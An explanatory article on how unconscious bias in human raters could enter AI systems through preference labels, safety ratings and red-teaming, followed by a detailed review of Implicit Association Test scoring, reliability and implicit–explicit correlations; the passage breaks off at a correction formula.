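# Unconscious bias in the human raters behind AI feedback and safety evaluations

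## How human ratings shape AI systems, and what unconscious bias would mean

Developers of large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, pay people to judge what the models write. These raters may be called annotators, safety evaluators or red-teamers. Developers use their judgements to help train new models and to help decide whether a finished model is safe to release. Unconscious bias usually means a tendency to treat members of a social group differently because of an association that one is unaware of or would not endorse. Psychologists have argued over it since the 1990s, often in relation to doctors or employers. Whether it affects AI systems through their raters depends on how ratings shape a model's behaviour and on what "unconscious" means when applied to a rater.

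### Where people's judgements enter

According to Anthropic's September 2026 system card (the safety document that accompanies a new model) for its Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 models, the company engages workers through data platforms for "preference selection, safety evaluation, and adversarial testing". Raters' judgements enter an AI system through these three jobs.

In preference selection, a rater reads a user's request and two answers from a model, then records which answer is better. Developers collect many thousands of these records, called preference labels, and use them to train a reward model, a separate model that gives any answer a score, roughly predicting how well raters would like it. Developers then use these scores to train the main model. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*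 (2026) explains that the method relies on human judgment because nobody can easily write down a formula for a good answer, but people can often recognise one.

A safety rating is a rater's verdict on whether an answer is harmful or breaks a policy. The rater usually applies a written rule and may judge a single text on its own. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* traces such human judgements into classifiers like Llama Guard, Meta's filter for harmful text, and into the benchmarks developers use to compare models. A safety rating can therefore affect the public even if it isn't used to train a chatbot, by determining what a filter blocks or whether a model passes its tests.

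In adversarial testing, red-teamers try to make a model produce harmful output so that the developer can find its failures. They choose which harms to try for and judge whether each reply counts as a failure. Someone else can recheck those judgments from the transcripts, but there is no transcript of an attack that nobody thought to try. Some red-teamers are specialists. For Mythos 5.1, Anthropic had panels of experts and non-experts probe the model for help with biological and chemical weapons and score the results on standard rubrics.

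### One pair of answers, from label to trained model

Suppose a user types, "My landlord been said he gon fix the heat. What I'm supposed to do?" The message is in African American Language (AAL), a variety of English that many Black Americans speak. The stressed "been" means the landlord promised this long ago. The model in training produces two answers. In answer A, it uses formal English to advise the user to check the lease, send a dated letter and call the city's housing inspector. In answer B, it gives the same advice in casual English close to the user's own.

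A rater sees two answers side by side, with written instructions to follow, and compares them by clicking a step on a scale, such as "A is slightly better". Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes scales of five or eight steps, running from a strong preference for one answer to a strong preference for the other. The eight-step scale has no midpoint, so the rater cannot declare a tie.

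The developer then reduces her click to a binary label, A chosen and B rejected, which doesn't record how strongly she preferred A or why. She may have found A clearer, or found B's imitation of the user patronising, which would be a respectable reason. Or the dialect may have made B sound less competent to her. The label also doesn't show that A is good, since, as Lambert points out, the chosen answer only has to be better than the alternative on the screen.

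The next step is to train a reward model, which takes a request and one answer and returns a number. Training adjusts the model until it gives the chosen answer a higher number than the rejected one in each pair. A single pair has very little influence, so the model learns whatever tends to separate chosen from rejected answers across the whole set, such as accuracy, politeness, and numbered steps. It also learns to score dialect lower if raters passed over answers written in dialect often enough.

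The next stage runs without human raters. *Large Language Models* (2026), a plain-language overview for engineers, describes it for InstructGPT, an early instruction-following model from OpenAI. The language model wrote answers, the reward model scored them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm called proximal policy optimization used the scores to update the language model's weights. In the example, answers that resemble A now earn higher scores, so the trained model writes more of them when it answers tenants whose questions the rater never saw. Some developers leave out the reward model and train the main model directly on the chosen and rejected answers, a method called direct preference optimization, and the rater's label steers the model toward answers like A in this case too.

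Random errors, such as a tired rater's misclick, add noise that other people's labels mostly cancel out. Collecting more labels does not remove a shared bias, which pushes most raters the same way. Raters often disagree. In *Human or Synthetic?* (2026), Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues had two people judge the same 50 pairs for helpfulness and another 50 for summary quality. The two agreed on 80% of the first set and 60% of the second. The samples were small and both judges co-wrote the paper, but a much larger Anthropic dataset from 2022 had an agreement rate of 63%. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* cites a review that found most major RLHF papers omit agreement rates from their methods sections. Publishing these rates would help with noise but do little to expose a shared bias, because raters with the same association agree with each other.

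### How much of the signal still comes from people

Nobody outside the leading companies can say what percentage of the preference data used in the latest models comes from humans rather than AI. Lambert calls the balance "unknown" and writes that, as of 2026, no open model has been released with its full human preference data and collection methods. The evidence consists of prices, a few open recipes and some partial statements by developers.

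AI labels are much cheaper than human labels. Lambert's *Lecture 7* estimates that one human preference label costs between $1 and $10 or more, and an AI label less than a cent. Banerjee and colleagues estimate $1.30 for an example with a human label, and one or two cents for an example that an AI model both writes and labels. They trained three small open models on each kind of data with equal budgets. At budgets up to $1,000, the AI-made data always matched or beat the human data. Human data did better on helpfulness for two of the three models once the budget for it reached $13,000, but it never did better on summaries. An AI judge decided which answers won, so the comparison could favour what AI models prefer, although the judge agreed with the two human checkers about as often as they agreed with each other.

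AI feedback can be the default even while companies depend on human judgments, because human labels often reach a model through an AI rater. Lambert says that AI feedback became the default after some early doubts, but also reports that the leading companies still treat human preference data as a competitive advantage. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) reports that most providers depend heavily on human feedback and disclose little about how they use it. NVIDIA's published recipes show how human labels are used to train AI raters. For *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), the company trained a reward model on 82,000 preference pairs, about 50,000 of which came from two collections of human labels, HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3. In *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026), a large AI model reasons about two candidate answers in each conversation, then scores and ranks them without human scoring at that stage.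 But the recipe follows *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), where the AI judge's training data included HelpSteer3 and public votes from a site that compares chatbots, along with synthetic safety examples. If the human labels carried a bias and the judge learned it, the judge would apply it to every answer it scores.

Safety testing also mixes human and automated work. Anthropic's July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5 repeats the sentence about paid workers, but Anthropic ran only automated chemical and biological tests on that model, reasoning that it did not go beyond an earlier one. Anthropic used expert panels again in September for Mythos 5.1. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes some tests in which attacker models wrote a fixed set of prompts meant to break the model's safety training, and others that drew on requests from human red-teamers. In *Claude Opus 4.6*, about an earlier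 Claude model, the commentator thezvi complained that Claude itself did most of the evaluating in the system card. Anthropic's *Training Data Summary* (2026) for Opus 5 lists preference data among the model's training text without identifying who or what supplied the preferences. People clearly still work at all three entry points. Given the prices, they probably produce a minority of the labels by count, but this is an inference, and no one has published a figure.

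Lambert reports a rule of thumb from the early debates that human data is high in noise and low in bias, while AI data is low in noise and high in bias. "Bias" here is the statistical term for any systematic error. The rule holds only to the extent that human errors scatter in different directions, and an association shared by most raters would push their errors in the same direction.

### What "implicit" and "unconscious" mean

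An attitude is a liking or dislike of something, while a stereotype is an association of a group with a trait. A person can easily be fond of old people and still think of them as hopeless with computers. In rating work, the difference could determine which labels are biased. A rater who associates AAL with anger might mark harmless AAL posts as threatening but not as inaccurate, whereas a rater who generally dislikes AAL speakers might score their posts lower on every measure.

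An explicit attitude is one that a person reports when asked. An implicit attitude is one that a researcher infers from behaviour on a task without asking about the attitude. One such task is the Implicit Association Test (IAT), which times how quickly people sort words or pictures into categories. The distinction doesn't depend on whether people are aware of their attitudes. A rater may know that he dislikes a group, lie about it on a questionnaire, and show the dislike on a timed task, so an implicit measure can detect a fully conscious attitude. Implicit attitudes came to be confused with unconscious ones because the psychologists Anthony Greenwald and Mahzarin Banaji included failure of introspection in their 1995 definition of implicit attitudes, which became standard. That definition makes every implicit attitude unconscious, so it leaves no room to ask whether a person knows about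 the attitude behind a test score.

"Unconscious" is ambiguous. A rater who finds African American Language slightly menacing may be unaware of that attitude and sincerely deny it if asked. Or she may know she has the attitude but not where it came from. The second is a weak sense of the word, since people usually know their tastes in accents or music even though few can trace their origins.

A rater may also know about her attitude without realising that it changes her labels. In a 1974 experiment by Landy and Sigall, male judges gave essays by women higher marks when a photograph showed the writer as attractive. Such a judge could know that he found the writer attractive and still believe he was marking the prose. Finally, a rater may know about both the attitude and its effect but be unable to prevent the effect. She notices her unease and tries to set it aside, yet still marks more posts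 as toxic than she thinks she should. People often call this bias unconscious too, although she is aware of it and just can't control it.

A developer who wants better labels has to know which of these conditions is present. A questionnaire about attitudes would miss a rater who is unaware of her attitude. It would identify a rater who is unaware only of how her attitude affects her labels, but she would still vouch for them, and telling her to put personal feelings aside would not help because she believes she already has. A rater who lacks control doesn't need to be persuaded that her attitude affects her labels, but she might need more time for each item or a different task.

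### Four raters and one post

In a hypothetical toxicity check, four raters all mark the same post as toxic: "Auntie ain't playing with y'all this year, she done made everybody a big-ass plate." The post is affectionate praise for an aunt who took the cooking seriously and served everyone a huge helping.

One of them dislikes Black Americans and says so. His attitude is explicit, and the developer could discover it by asking him.

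Another rater would be upset to hear that she had treated the post unfairly. She believes that no dialect is worse than any other, but she also associates this one with hostility, so the post sounds aggressive to her. If a supervisor asked about her rating, she would point to the post's tone. She may not know that she holds the association, or she may half suspect it and assume that it doesn't affect her work.

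The rater at the next desk has no reaction to the post. Under the guideline, he must mark anything that contains a word from a list of profanities, which includes "ass". In "big-ass" the word only intensifies the adjective, as it often does in AAL, but the guideline makes no allowance for that, which is the fault of whoever wrote the list.

The last rater does not know the idiom, so he takes "ain't playing with y'all" for a threat and "big-ass" for a remark about somebody's body. He would change his answer if he were given a one-line translation.

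All four raters give the post the same label, so a filter or reward model trained on their labels shifts by the same amount whichever rater supplied which. Only the woman who would disown her association has an unconscious bias. Rewriting the post in White Mainstream English ("My aunt took the cooking seriously this year and gave everyone a huge plate") is a useful check, because a changed verdict shows that the wording or the dialect made the difference. It would not distinguish her from the others, though, since all four raters would probably pass the new version. To separate them, one has to correct the word list, supply the translation, or ask about attitudes directly. So even a solid finding that raters flag harmless AAL too often does not establish the cause. The causes will also be harder to separate in real raters. Someone who half expects hostility from a speaker may be quicker to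 hear a threat in an unfamiliar phrase, in which case both the association and the misreading contribute to the label.

Raters have other habits, which they may not notice, that respond to the form or position of a text rather than to a social group. Lambert lists preferences for long answers and for certain kinds of formatting, as well as prefix bias, in which the opening words of an answer count for too much. A rater may also favour whichever answer appears first. These habits could have a large effect on a rater's labels without her knowing. AI judges have similar habits, and Banerjee and colleagues put the candidate answers in random order and took 32 votes on each pair to limit their judge's position bias. Developers can often correct for these habits mechanically. NVIDIA's *Nemotron-Cascade 2*, for instance, adjusts rewards for the length of the answer. Social associations are harder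 to correct for because they can't be counted the way words can. The two kinds of bias can also be mistaken for each other. If the AAL answers in a dataset happen to be shorter, a preference for length will look like prejudice against the dialect.

### The argument in four premises

The case for taking unconscious bias in raters seriously as a problem for AI runs as follows.

1. Associations about social groups that a rater does not report can be measured in that individual rater.
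2. These associations are distinct from the attitudes that the rater avows.
3. They change the judgements that the rater makes in rating tasks.
4. The change survives into reward signals and safety verdicts.

If all four premises are true, then associations that raters do not report having change how AI systems behave and whether they pass their safety tests. Calling this bias unconscious also requires that raters be unaware of the associations or of their effects. The second premise does not guarantee this, because people also withhold attitudes they know they have.

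Each premise can fail while the others hold. A test might be too inconsistent to characterise one rater but still detect, on average over thousands of people, something distinct from what they report. The first premise would then fail as a basis for screening individuals, but the rest of the argument would still hold for the group. Or a test might be perfectly consistent but measure only an attitude that the rater had not mentioned but would readily acknowledge if asked. The second premise would then be false, although the attitude could still distort labels. The third premise could fail by itself if raters hold such associations but these don't affect their labels, for example because the raters have plenty of time and a clear rule to apply.

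The fourth premise has less to do with psychology than the other three. A bias might be diluted by averaging over raters who don't share it, or by adding many labels from AI judges that never learned from the human labels. The fourth premise could also hold for labels whose bias is not unconscious. A reward model trained on the word-list rater's verdicts learns his guideline's mistake as readily as it would learn a prejudice, so a model that penalises AAL is not by itself evidence for any of the first three premises.

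## How implicit and explicit attitudes are measured

The first premise holds only if a researcher can test an individual rater and detect associations she has not reported. Researchers usually use the Implicit Association Test (IAT) for this. In *Best research practices for using the Implicit Association Test*, Greenwald, Brendl and colleagues (2021) count more than 3,000 peer-reviewed articles that report research with the IAT.

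### The IAT, block by block

*Measuring Individual Differences in Implicit Cognition* (Greenwald, McGhee and Schwartz, 1998) introduced the Implicit Association Test with a thought experiment. A person can easily say "hello" to every male face or name and "goodbye" to every female one. Then the rule for names flips, so that "hello" goes with male faces and female names. Sorting faces alone or names alone is still easy, but sorting a mixture of the two is slow and produces mistakes, because the person must now give the same response to things they don't associate with each other. How much the person slows down indicates how strongly they link faces and names of the same gender.

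The race IAT uses Black and White faces and pleasant and unpleasant words. A face or a word appears on a screen, and the rater sorts it by pressing a left or right key as fast as she can. *Understanding and Using the Implicit Association Test* (Greenwald, Nosek and Banaji, 2003) analysed a version with seven blocks.

| Block | Trials | Left key | Right key |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | White faces | Black faces |
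| 2 | 20 | Pleasant words | Unpleasant words |
| 3 | 20 | White faces and pleasant words | Black faces and unpleasant words |
| 4 | 40 | As in block 3 | As in block 3 |
| 5 | 40 | Black faces | White faces |
| 6 | 20 | Black faces and pleasant words | White faces and unpleasant words |
| 7 | 40 | As in block 6 | As in block 6 |

In blocks 1 and 2, the rater learns which keys to press. In blocks 3 and 4, faces and words alternate, and she uses the same key for White faces and pleasant words. Block 5 switches the keys for the faces, with extra trials to weaken the old habit. Blocks 6 and 7 repeat the combined task with Black faces and pleasant words on the same key. If she presses the wrong key, a red X appears and she must press the correct one to continue. If she is faster in blocks 3 and 4 than in blocks 6 and 7, the researcher infers, without asking her opinion of either group, that she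 associates White faces with pleasant things more strongly than she does Black faces.

Half the people who take the test get the two pairings in the opposite order. Whichever pairing comes first tends to look stronger, probably because practice with one pairing interferes with learning the other.

Each of the 1998 experiments had five steps. The first experiment compared flowers with insects, where almost everyone has the same preference, and the test detected it. The test also detected opposite preferences in Korean American and Japanese American students. The last experiment tested race, using first names such as Latonya and Meredith instead of faces. White students who described themselves as unprejudiced still found the task easier when White names shared a key with pleasant words. This result suggests using the test on raters, most of whom would also describe themselves as unprejudiced.

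An IAT score measures a rater's attitude toward one group relative to another. A rater who likes both groups but slightly prefers one can therefore get the same score as a rater who is neutral about one group and hostile to the other. If hostility makes people mark harmless posts as toxic and mild favouritism doesn't, these two raters would label posts differently despite having the same score.

### From response times to a D score

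Researchers first scored the Implicit Association Test by comparing response times in blocks 4 and 7 only. They counted any time under 300 milliseconds (ms) as 300 and any time over 3,000 as 3,000, took logarithms, and subtracted one block's average from the other's. This made slow people look more biased than quick ones, since people who take longer over everything also tend to show bigger gaps between blocks. In 2003 Greenwald and colleagues tried alternatives on tens of thousands of tests completed on a public website. They settled on the D score, which divides each person's gap by the spread of that person's own times.

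1. Delete any trial slower than 10,000 ms, and discard the whole record of anyone who answered more than a tenth of the trials in under 300 ms.
2. In each of blocks 3, 4, 6 and 7, find the mean time of the correct answers. Replace the time of each wrong answer with that mean plus 600 ms.
3. Average the times in each block to get M₃, M₄, M₆ and M₇.
4. Find the standard deviation of all the person's original times in blocks 3 and 6 together (S₃₆), and do the same for blocks 4 and 7 (S₄₇).
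5. Divide each difference between block means by its standard deviation, and average the two results.

As a formula:

D = ½ × [(M₆ − M₃) / S₃₆ + (M₇ − M₄) / S₄₇]

Suppose the rater who read the post about the aunt's cooking as aggressive takes this test. In both pairs of blocks, she averages 700 ms when White faces share a key with pleasant words and 850 ms when Black faces do, and her times have a standard deviation of 300 ms. Each fraction is 150/300, so D = 0.5. The positive sign means she associates White faces with pleasant words more strongly than she does Black faces.

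A colleague who takes 50% longer on everything might average 1,050 and 1,275 ms with a standard deviation of 450 ms. His gap is 225 ms instead of 150, but his D is also 0.5. The correction makes a large difference in real data. Greenwald and colleagues studied strong supporters of George W. Bush or Al Gore in the 2000 election who took a test about the two candidates. By the plain difference in means, the slowest people seemed to favour their candidate about six times as strongly as the fastest. With D, the ratio fell to 1.4.

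The score includes errors because people make more of them in the harder pairing. If the rater pressed the wrong key on four of the 40 trials in block 7, each mistake would be scored as 1,450 ms, and the block mean would rise from 850 to 910. The second fraction would become 0.7, and her D would rise to 0.6. When the program makes people correct their mistakes, as the website did, the scorer can use the time to the corrected answer instead of adding the 600 ms penalty, because the second key press already adds about half a second.

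The rule about fast answers removes people who press keys without reading. In the election data, it excluded 1.1% of participants, who got 35.7% of trials wrong, compared with 8.7% for everyone else. A paid rater who wants to get back to her queue might well press keys without reading too. Slow answers are kept if they take less than ten seconds, and excluding slow participants made the scores worse.

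The website showed visitors their result as a strong, medium, slight or negligible association, using the conventional cut-offs for effect sizes, under which a score of 0.5 is medium.

### Implicit measures that do not sort people by group

The IAT makes the rater classify people by race, and its score compares her performance under two rules that she has to switch between. Two other implicit measures avoid this.

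Evaluative priming is older than the IAT. In the version that Russell Fazio and colleagues used for race in 1995, a photograph of a face appears briefly, followed by an adjective such as "awful" or "delightful", and the person presses a key to say whether the adjective is good or bad. If the person is faster to answer "bad" and slower to answer "good" after Black faces than after White faces, the researcher infers a negative attitude toward Black people. The person judges only the adjectives, and the rule stays the same throughout, so skill at switching between rules is less likely to affect the result than in the IAT. However, the measure is noisy because the effects are small compared with ordinary variation in response times, and in 1998 Greenwald and colleagues noted conflicting evidence on whether priming could detect differences between individuals.

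The affect misattribution procedure, which Keith Payne and colleagues introduced in 2005, doesn't use response times, so being slow or bad at switching tasks hardly affects the result. A face appears for less than a tenth of a second, followed by a Chinese character and then a patch of visual noise. The person, who can't read Chinese, tries to ignore the face and says whether the character is more or less pleasant than average. Someone who calls 60% of characters pleasant after White faces and 45% after Black faces has a gap of 15 percentage points. The procedure also resembles rating work, since the person judges one thing while something irrelevant could sway the judgment. But Yoav Bar-Anan and Brian Nosek reported in 2012 that the effect was largest in people who said they had rated the faces on purpose. For those people, the procedure is closer to a questionnaire, because they are giving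 their opinion of the faces.

Neither the IAT nor its shorter versions can easily measure associations with a combination of groups, such as Black women. In pilot tests by Greenwald and colleagues, people sorting Black women from Black men seemed to respond to gender alone, because gender was enough to sort them correctly. In *Picturing Perceptions*, Khanna, Chen and colleagues (2026) used a forced-choice task instead. They showed 283 American adults pairs of photographs, asked which person was likely to earn more, and compared the choices with official earnings statistics. Each photograph shows race and gender together, and the format is close to preference labelling. However, the task measures mistaken beliefs about earnings, which a person can hold without disliking anyone.

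### Asking raters directly

The simplest explicit measure is the feeling thermometer. In the 2003 research, people rated how warmly they felt towards each group from 0 (coldest) to 10 (warmest), and the researchers subtracted one rating from the other. A rater who gives White people 8 and Black people 6 has an explicit preference of 2 points for White people. The separate ratings also distinguish someone who gives both groups 9 from someone who gives both 2, which an IAT score does not. Greenwald and colleagues combined the thermometer difference with a single question about which group people preferred and by how much.

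Few raters who want to keep their jobs will admit to feeling cold towards a racial group, so racism scales use questions about politics instead. On the Modern Racism Scale, which John McConahay developed in the United States, people rate how much they agree, for example, that discrimination against Black people is no longer a problem. Critics object that a conservative may agree for reasons unrelated to race. This matters for labelling because a rater with a high score may simply have a narrower idea of what counts as racist.

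The best-known sexism scale, Peter Glick and Susan Fiske's Ambivalent Sexism Inventory, separates hostile sexism (the belief that women want power over men) from benevolent sexism (the belief that women need men's protection). The two could affect ratings differently. A rater high in benevolent sexism might be quick to flag abuse of women but see nothing wrong with an answer that talks down to them.

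Ratings of warmth and competence measure stereotypes more directly. People judge how friendly and how capable the members of a group are, and the two ratings often differ. For example, Americans tend to rate old people as warm but not very competent. Researchers often ask how society sees a group instead of how the respondent does. This makes it easier to answer honestly, but respondents can accurately report a stereotype they don't believe.

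All of these measures depend on what the rater can notice about herself and is willing to say. They are still useful because they are inexpensive, can cover liking, political belief and stereotypes separately, and are the only way to find out which attitudes a rater says she holds. Those stated attitudes are the point of comparison for the second premise.

### What else an IAT score may contain

Greenwald and colleagues describe the IAT as a measure "presumably of association strengths". Other factors also slow people's responses when the pairings change, and critics have argued about each of them for over twenty years.

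Familiarity can affect scores on the Implicit Association Test (IAT). In 2001, Miguel Brendl and colleagues showed that a category people don't know can look like one they dislike, because they are slow to sort its members. The 2021 guidelines accept this and advise against using the test with unfamiliar categories. This would be a problem for a developer who built an IAT to compare African American Language (AAL) with White Mainstream English. A rater who learned English outside the United States might take a moment to recognise each AAL sentence and therefore appear prejudiced. A version with Black and White faces would avoid that, but it would measure an attitude to people, which might not carry over to the way they write.

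A score may also reflect what a person knows about her culture. Someone who knows that films and news reports link Black men with danger may find that pairing easier even if she rejects it. Michael Olson and Fazio tried to reduce this effect by replacing the labels "pleasant" and "unpleasant" with "I like" and "I don't like". The distinction between cultural knowledge and personal attitudes may not matter to a developer, since an association that a rater rejects could still make a post sound threatening to her.

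IAT scores may also partly reflect mental agility. McFarland and Crouch found in 2002 that people's scores on tests of racism and self-esteem correlated with their scores on unrelated IATs and with their response speed. They concluded that the IAT partly measures general cognitive ability. In *The Implicit Association Test's D Measure Can Minimize a Cognitive Skill Confound*, Cai, Sriram and colleagues rescored the same data with D, and the link with speed disappeared. McFarland co-authored the reanalysis, so the two sides agree about speed. Similarly, in the large website samples, the average correlation between score and response speed was about 0.3 for differences in milliseconds and 0.04 or less for the simplest versions of D. But agility also includes switching between rules, and dividing by the spread of a person's response times, as D does, does not obviously remove the effect of a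 particular difficulty with switching.

People can also fake the test by slowing down in the easy blocks. If the rater in the example had slowed her average there from 700 ms to 850 ms, her D would have been zero. The 1998 paper suggested only that the test "may resist masking", and people who have never taken it usually don't know how to fake it. Klaus Fiedler and Matthias Bluemke reported in 2005 that people with some experience of it could shift their scores on request. A rater whose job depended on the result would have a motive to fake it and could look up the method.

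Ulrich Schimmack made a broader criticism in a 2021 article subtitled "A Method in Search of a Construct". He reanalysed studies in which the same people had taken several implicit and explicit measures. If implicit measures capture a separate attitude, they should have something in common that self-reports lack, but he found little sign of this. He also estimated that only about 20% of the variation in race IAT scores reflects racial preferences, which implies a correlation of about 0.45 between the scores and those preferences.

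Benedek Kurdi, Kate Ratliff and William Cunningham replied that a test can capture how an attitude works automatically even if a questionnaire captures the same attitude, and that experimental evidence should count as well as correlations. Michelangelo Vianello and Bar-Anan, whose data Schimmack had used, defended a model with two related attitudes, one for each kind of measure. The argument over whether there are one or two attitudes concerns the second premise. The first premise holds as long as the score contains some racial preference, which both sides accept, and nobody can say how much of any one person's score comes from that preference.

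On his blog, Replication Index, Schimmack also objects to researchers correcting their results for measurement error before they report how well the IAT predicts behaviour. The corrected figure estimates how well a perfectly reliable IAT would predict behaviour, but a developer would have to use the real test, which has measurement error.

### How much one rater's score is worth

A test's reliability includes its internal consistency, which is the extent to which its parts agree, and its test-retest reliability, which is the correlation between scores when the same people take it twice. *Implicit Social Cognition* (Greenwald and Lai, 2020) reports a meta-analysis that found an average internal consistency of 0.80 across 257 studies and an average retest correlation of 0.50 across 58.

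Roughly 80% of the variation in scores on a given day is systematic, but only about 50% of the variation persists on another occasion. The remaining 30% is systematic but specific to that day, and might come from mood, something the person had just read, or their strategy for pressing the keys. Slow changes in attitude don't explain it, because retests after the longest intervals agreed with the first test about as well as retests within two days did.

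If a test is meant to measure something lasting about a person, a retest correlation of 0.5 means that half the variance in scores is error. The typical error is then √(1 − 0.5), or about 0.71, times the standard deviation of scores across people. The 95% margin is 1.96 times that error, or about 1.4 standard deviations either way. In the 2003 website data, the average race score was 1.0 standard deviation above zero, so the margin for a rater with an average score extends from below zero to well above the average.

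D scores on the race test usually have a standard deviation of roughly 0.4, so the margin of error is about 0.55. The rater who scored 0.5 could have a lasting score anywhere from −0.05 to 1.05, from no preference to a very strong one. The test is too imprecise to justify calling her score "medium".

If the developer only wants to know about her associations that afternoon, internal consistency is the relevant figure, and the margin of error shrinks to about 0.35. Her score of 0.5 would then be clearly above zero. But raters produce labels over weeks or months, and a result that holds for one afternoon is little evidence of her associations during the rest of that time.

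The developer also knows how other people score, and a statistician would combine that information with the rater's own score. Suppose a rater comes from a population like the website's, with an average 1.0 standard deviation above zero. Before she takes any test, the best guess is that her lasting score is at that average, give or take 1.4 standard deviations. If she then scores exactly at the average, the margin narrows to about 1.0. The test reduces the uncertainty but leaves most of it, and much of the evidence that she has the association comes from other people's results.

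Comparing two raters is harder still, because both scores contain error. Their scores have to differ by nearly two standard deviations, or about 0.8 on the D scale, before the developer can be confident that the higher scorer has the stronger association. If scores follow a bell curve, only about one pair of raters in six will differ by that much.

Greenwald and colleagues, who include the test's inventor, agree that a single IAT is not accurate enough to diagnose an individual. They propose averaging repeated tests, as is done with blood pressure readings. In data that followed people over two years, the average of eight IATs had a retest reliability of 0.89, which matches what the standard formula for lengthening a test predicts from a single-test reliability of 0.50. At that level, the margin around the rater's score falls to about 0.2, so an average of 0.5 would be clearly positive. Each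 test takes five to ten minutes, so giving a rater eight is feasible, but scores tend to be less extreme after the first test, and eight sessions give the rater time to learn how to fake the results.

Shortening the test by cutting trials would save time but, according to the 2021 guidelines, may lower retest reliability. Nosek, Bar-Anan and colleagues (2014), in *Understanding and Using the Brief Implicit Association Test*, found that D scoring is also the best scoring method for a version with fewer trials, but good scoring can't recover the information that the omitted trials would have provided.

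### What a pool's scores can show

Random error shrinks when a developer averages over raters. With 100 raters, the margin of error for the average score is about 0.2 standard deviations, or 0.08 on the D scale. An average of 0.4 would be far from zero relative to that margin. The developer could also compare raters from two vendors, or test whether a training course had changed the average, provided that an untrained group also took the test twice. A retest correlation of 0.5 is adequate for these purposes.

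As with preference labels, averaging does not remove an error that most raters share. If the whole pool is unfamiliar with a dialect, the average score will be wrong even though it is precise.

Researchers also disagree about whether a score of zero on the race test means no preference, which matters more for pools of raters than for individuals. Hart Blanton and colleagues argued in 2015 that people without a racial preference score about half a standard deviation above zero. If so, the usual scoring labels too many people as biased. If a pool's scores follow a bell curve with an average 1.0 standard deviation above zero, 84% of the pool would count as preferring White people on the usual scoring, but only 69% on Blanton's. Greenwald's side answers with a meta-analysis of 36 studies and 9,808 people, which tested predictions that should fail if zero were in the wrong place. It estimated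 the error at −0.005 on the D scale, which is very close to zero. The meta-analysis relies on Greenwald's own theory of how attitudes, stereotypes and identity are related, so a critic who rejects the theory needn't accept the result. A developer can avoid the dispute by comparing groups of raters with each other instead of with zero.

So the first premise holds for a pool of raters, though there is some doubt about what exactly the score measures. It fails for one rater who has taken the test once. Suppose a developer tests 100 raters and dismisses the ten with the highest scores. If the same 100 took the test again, only about three of those ten would be in the top ten again.

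## Whether a gap between the two measures shows an unconscious attitude

The second premise is that the associations an implicit measure detects are distinct from the attitudes a rater reports. Psychologists usually support it with a dissociation, in which implicit and explicit measures of the same thing diverge. The measures can differ in their average levels, in how they rank people, or in the behaviour they predict. A pool of raters can show any one of these differences without the others, and none of them directly shows what a rater is aware of.

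### Levels, rankings and behaviour

People generally show more bias on implicit tests than on survey questions about prejudice, according to In-Mind's *Does it matter if people are aware of their implicit racial bias?*. A developer might find that 100 raters report equal average warmth toward Black and White people on the feeling thermometer but have an average D score of 0.4 on the race IAT. This difference is hard to interpret because points of warmth and D scores have no common unit. The developer can only ask whether each average is above zero, and psychologists dispute which race IAT score indicates no bias. The two measures might also rank the raters identically, as they would if raters who reported a preference of 0, 1 and 2 points for White people had D scores of 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8.

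A low correlation means that the two measures rank people differently. *What Moderates Implicit–Explicit Consistency?* (Hofmann, Gschwendner and colleagues, 2005) cites a large study in which the correlation was −0.05 for attitudes to men and women, so the sex someone claimed to prefer was almost no help in guessing their IAT score. The averages could still match, with as many people scoring above their stated preference as below it.

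The measures can also predict different behaviour. Many psychologists expect implicit measures to predict spontaneous acts, such as how much someone smiles at a stranger, and explicit measures to predict deliberate ones, such as a vote. In well-known 1995 research by Russell Fazio and colleagues, white students' priming scores predicted how friendly a Black experimenter found them in a short conversation. Their scores on the Modern Racism Scale predicted their opinions about the acquittal of the police officers who beat Rodney King. The two sets of scores were unrelated.

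In a 2009 meta-analysis of 122 research reports, Greenwald and colleagues found that IAT scores had an average correlation of 0.27 with behaviour, judgements and bodily responses, compared with 0.36 for self-report. Self-report did worse on socially sensitive topics. Frederick Oswald and colleagues disagreed in 2013, after finding that the IAT predicted racial and ethnic discrimination no better than simple questionnaires did. Labelling a post is closer to a deliberate act, such as voting, than to a spontaneous one, such as smiling. If self-report is better at predicting deliberate behaviour and the IAT at predicting spontaneous behaviour, as is usually thought, a rater's stated attitudes should predict her labels better than her IAT score does, at least when she isn't rushing.

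### How closely the measures agree

The standard estimate of the correlation is 0.24, the average across 126 studies pooled by Hofmann, Gawronski and colleagues (2005) in *A meta-analysis on the correlation between the Implicit Association Test*. This means the two measures share about 6% of their variation, which is the square of the correlation. Nosek (2005), in *Moderators of the Relationship Between Implicit and Explicit Evaluation*, compared the measures for 57 pairs of things and found an average correlation of 0.36. His average may be higher because his questions matched the content of the tests more closely, and because laboratories tend to study topics where they expect the measures to disagree.

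Correlations vary widely around these averages. Nosek's highest correlation was 0.70, for attitudes to abortion, and the correlation for Bush and Gore in the 2000 election data was 0.86. In the meta-analysis, correlations were higher when people answered the questions more spontaneously and when the questions were about the same thing as the test. The feeling thermometer, for example, is closer in subject to a race IAT than a question about discrimination policy is.

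Nosek identified four further influences on the correlation between the two measures. It is lower when people are concerned about how their answers will look. It is higher when they hold strong attitudes, possibly because people who often think about a subject make their opinion automatic through practice. It is also higher when favouring one side means opposing the other, as with gun control and gun rights, but not men and women, since most people who like men have nothing against women. The correlation is also higher among people who believe their view is unusual. This counts against the idea that IAT scores mainly reflect knowledge of the culture, because if they did, people with unusual views should show less agreement between the measures.

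The two measures are unlikely to correlate highly for attitudes to AAL. Many raters have never formed a firm opinion about it, liking it does not require disliking other varieties of English, and few would want to admit to an employer that they find it unpleasant.

### Correcting for unreliable measurement

Random error in either measure also lowers the correlation. A standard formula estimates what it would be if both measures were perfectly reliable:

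corrected correlation = observed correlation / √(reliability of one measure × reliability of the other)

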